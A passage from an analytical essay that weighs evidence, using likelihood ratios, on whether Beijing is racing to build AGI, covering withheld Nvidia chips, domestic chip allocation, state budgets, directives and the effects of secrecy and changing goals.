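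The chips Beijing withheld would have added substantially to Chinese companies' computing power. Researchers estimate that by the end of 2026 these companies could have used the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s in overseas data centres, and that these centres supply about 30% of their AI computing, which implies a total of roughly 3.3 million H100s. An H200 is at least as fast as an H100, so the withheld chips were equivalent to about 18% of that total.

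Suppose a racing leadership would do this 10% of the time, and a leadership that put self-reliance first would do it 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, which lowers the probability of a race from 20% to about 5%. The true ratio may be closer to 1, because even a racing leadership might use the shipment to bargain with Washington, or fear that the American government could track or disable the hardware.

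The allocation of Chinese chips doesn't look like a race either. SMIC is running at 98% of its capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst at Maybank, a bank, quoted by Kok and colleagues. If officials were reserving chips for a national champion, DeepSeek would be an obvious choice. The analyst expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals, as would happen in a market. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has also been rationing computing power commercially, by limiting users who don't pay.

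**Central budgets** rank lower because money is easier to replace. If the state refuses to fund a lab, the lab can sell shares to Tencent. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites only $300 million in central funding, for an AI "megaproject" that ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The third phase of the Big Fund is more than 150 times as large. The comparison is imperfect because the megaproject predates ChatGPT and state banks supplied part of the Big Fund, but adjusting for those differences wouldn't close the gap.

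**Projects kept going despite losses** are the best evidence for telling a national goal from local and commercial ones, because a company or city will usually stop when the money runs out. Beijing enlarged its chip fund after a run of failures and scandals, but it doesn't seem to have done anything similar for AI labs. When the start-up 01.AI backed away from building its own large models, there was no sign that the state paid it to continue. This is weak evidence against a race, since stronger labs were still building theirs. Such evidence also takes years to appear, and officials sometimes keep a failing company alive to protect jobs.

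**Internal directives** do not rank higher, even though the centre writes them for people who have to act on them. Outsiders mostly learn of them through unnamed sources and rarely see the full text, and an order commits the centre to little until somebody enforces it. Reports can also conflict. At a big AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, heads of Chinese labs said that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. At the same time, the press was reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

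**Public plans** show what the leadership wants people to hear. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) describes Xi promoting open-source technology at the same conference. A leadership that wanted Chinese AI to be widely used would do that, but so would one that was behind in a race and wanted allies.

**Total capex** comes last because platforms would spend heavily under any of the three explanations.

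### If Beijing is hiding a race

A leadership racing to AGI might not want Washington to know. The Believer uses this argument to dismiss Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that China won't engage in unrestrained international competition.

Secrecy makes a lack of evidence less reassuring. By late 2026 there was no public report of the centre giving its scarcest chips to one lab. In the invented example, a leadership that is racing does this 50% of the time and one that wants self-reliance does it 5% of the time. If outsiders would always find out, the chance of seeing no report is 50% under a race and 95% under self-reliance, so the lack of a report lowers the probability of a race from 20% to about 12%. If a racing leadership could hide the allocation four times out of five, the chance of seeing no report under a race rises to 90%, and the probability of a race only falls to about 19%.

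Some kinds of evidence are harder to hide than others. A ministry can disguise a budget line, but projects kept going despite losses leave behind unpaid suppliers and court cases, so anyone worried about secrecy should rank central budgets below them. Chip allocation stays first because a very large cluster needs a building, cooling equipment and a power supply that satellites can see, but its ratio is lower because the images don't show whose models the chips are running. Secrecy is also a weaker explanation for the held-up H200s than for a missing report, because a secret programme would need computing power too.

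Some relevant Chinese work is public but described in different terms. Many American labs expect to reach AGI by having AI do AI research. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days, and reports that AI was writing 80% of MiniMax's new code by February 2026. Neither organization used the American labs' term for this, "recursive self-improvement", although the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating research is useful whatever a lab believes about AGI. But because labs can do this work without mentioning AGI, the absence of the word from a document is weak evidence about a lab's aims, as is its presence.

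A more awkward objection to the ranking is that China's route to AGI may depend less on chips. Many leading Chinese scientists think that AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world, such as through robots. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that state-funded institutes are testing this approach across a whole city. If the leadership were betting on it, holding back Nvidia chips would hinder it less, and a huge training cluster would be the wrong sign to look for. Chip allocation therefore ranks first only if China is pursuing AGI in the way American labs are.

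Spending on robots doesn't show that Beijing is pursuing AGI, because an ageing country has good reason to buy robots either way. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (not convinced that AGI is near and decisive), and suspects that officials who support robotics are thinking about a shrinking workforce.

### If Beijing's goals are changing

Evidence about intent also goes out of date. ChinaTalk called its verdict a snapshot of early 2025, and since then AGI has appeared in the five-year plan and state companies have bought stakes in DeepSeek. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) describes Beijing edging towards limits on foreign access to its best models. Such limits would count against the view that the leadership mainly wants Chinese AI to spread as widely as possible, at least abroad. They would be weaker evidence that China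 is racing to build AGI, since a government can treat a model as a strategic asset without trying to build AGI.

If leaders' goals can change quickly, the most useful evidence comes from decisions they can also change quickly. They can redirect a shipment of chips within weeks, so chip allocation still ranks first. Internal directives move up to second, ahead of central budgets and projects kept despite losses, because leaders with a new goal will issue orders before they rebuild the budget or abandon old projects. A five-year plan may be outdated by its second year. Total capex still ranks last, since much of it pays for buildings and equipment that companies chose a year or more earlier.

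The American rule of November 2026 may be changing Beijing's goals. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that it will turn Chinese chips from a back-up plan into a priority. If state support for Chinese chips jumps in 2027, that will be good evidence of the leadership's goals by then, but poor evidence of its goals when most existing data centres were planned.
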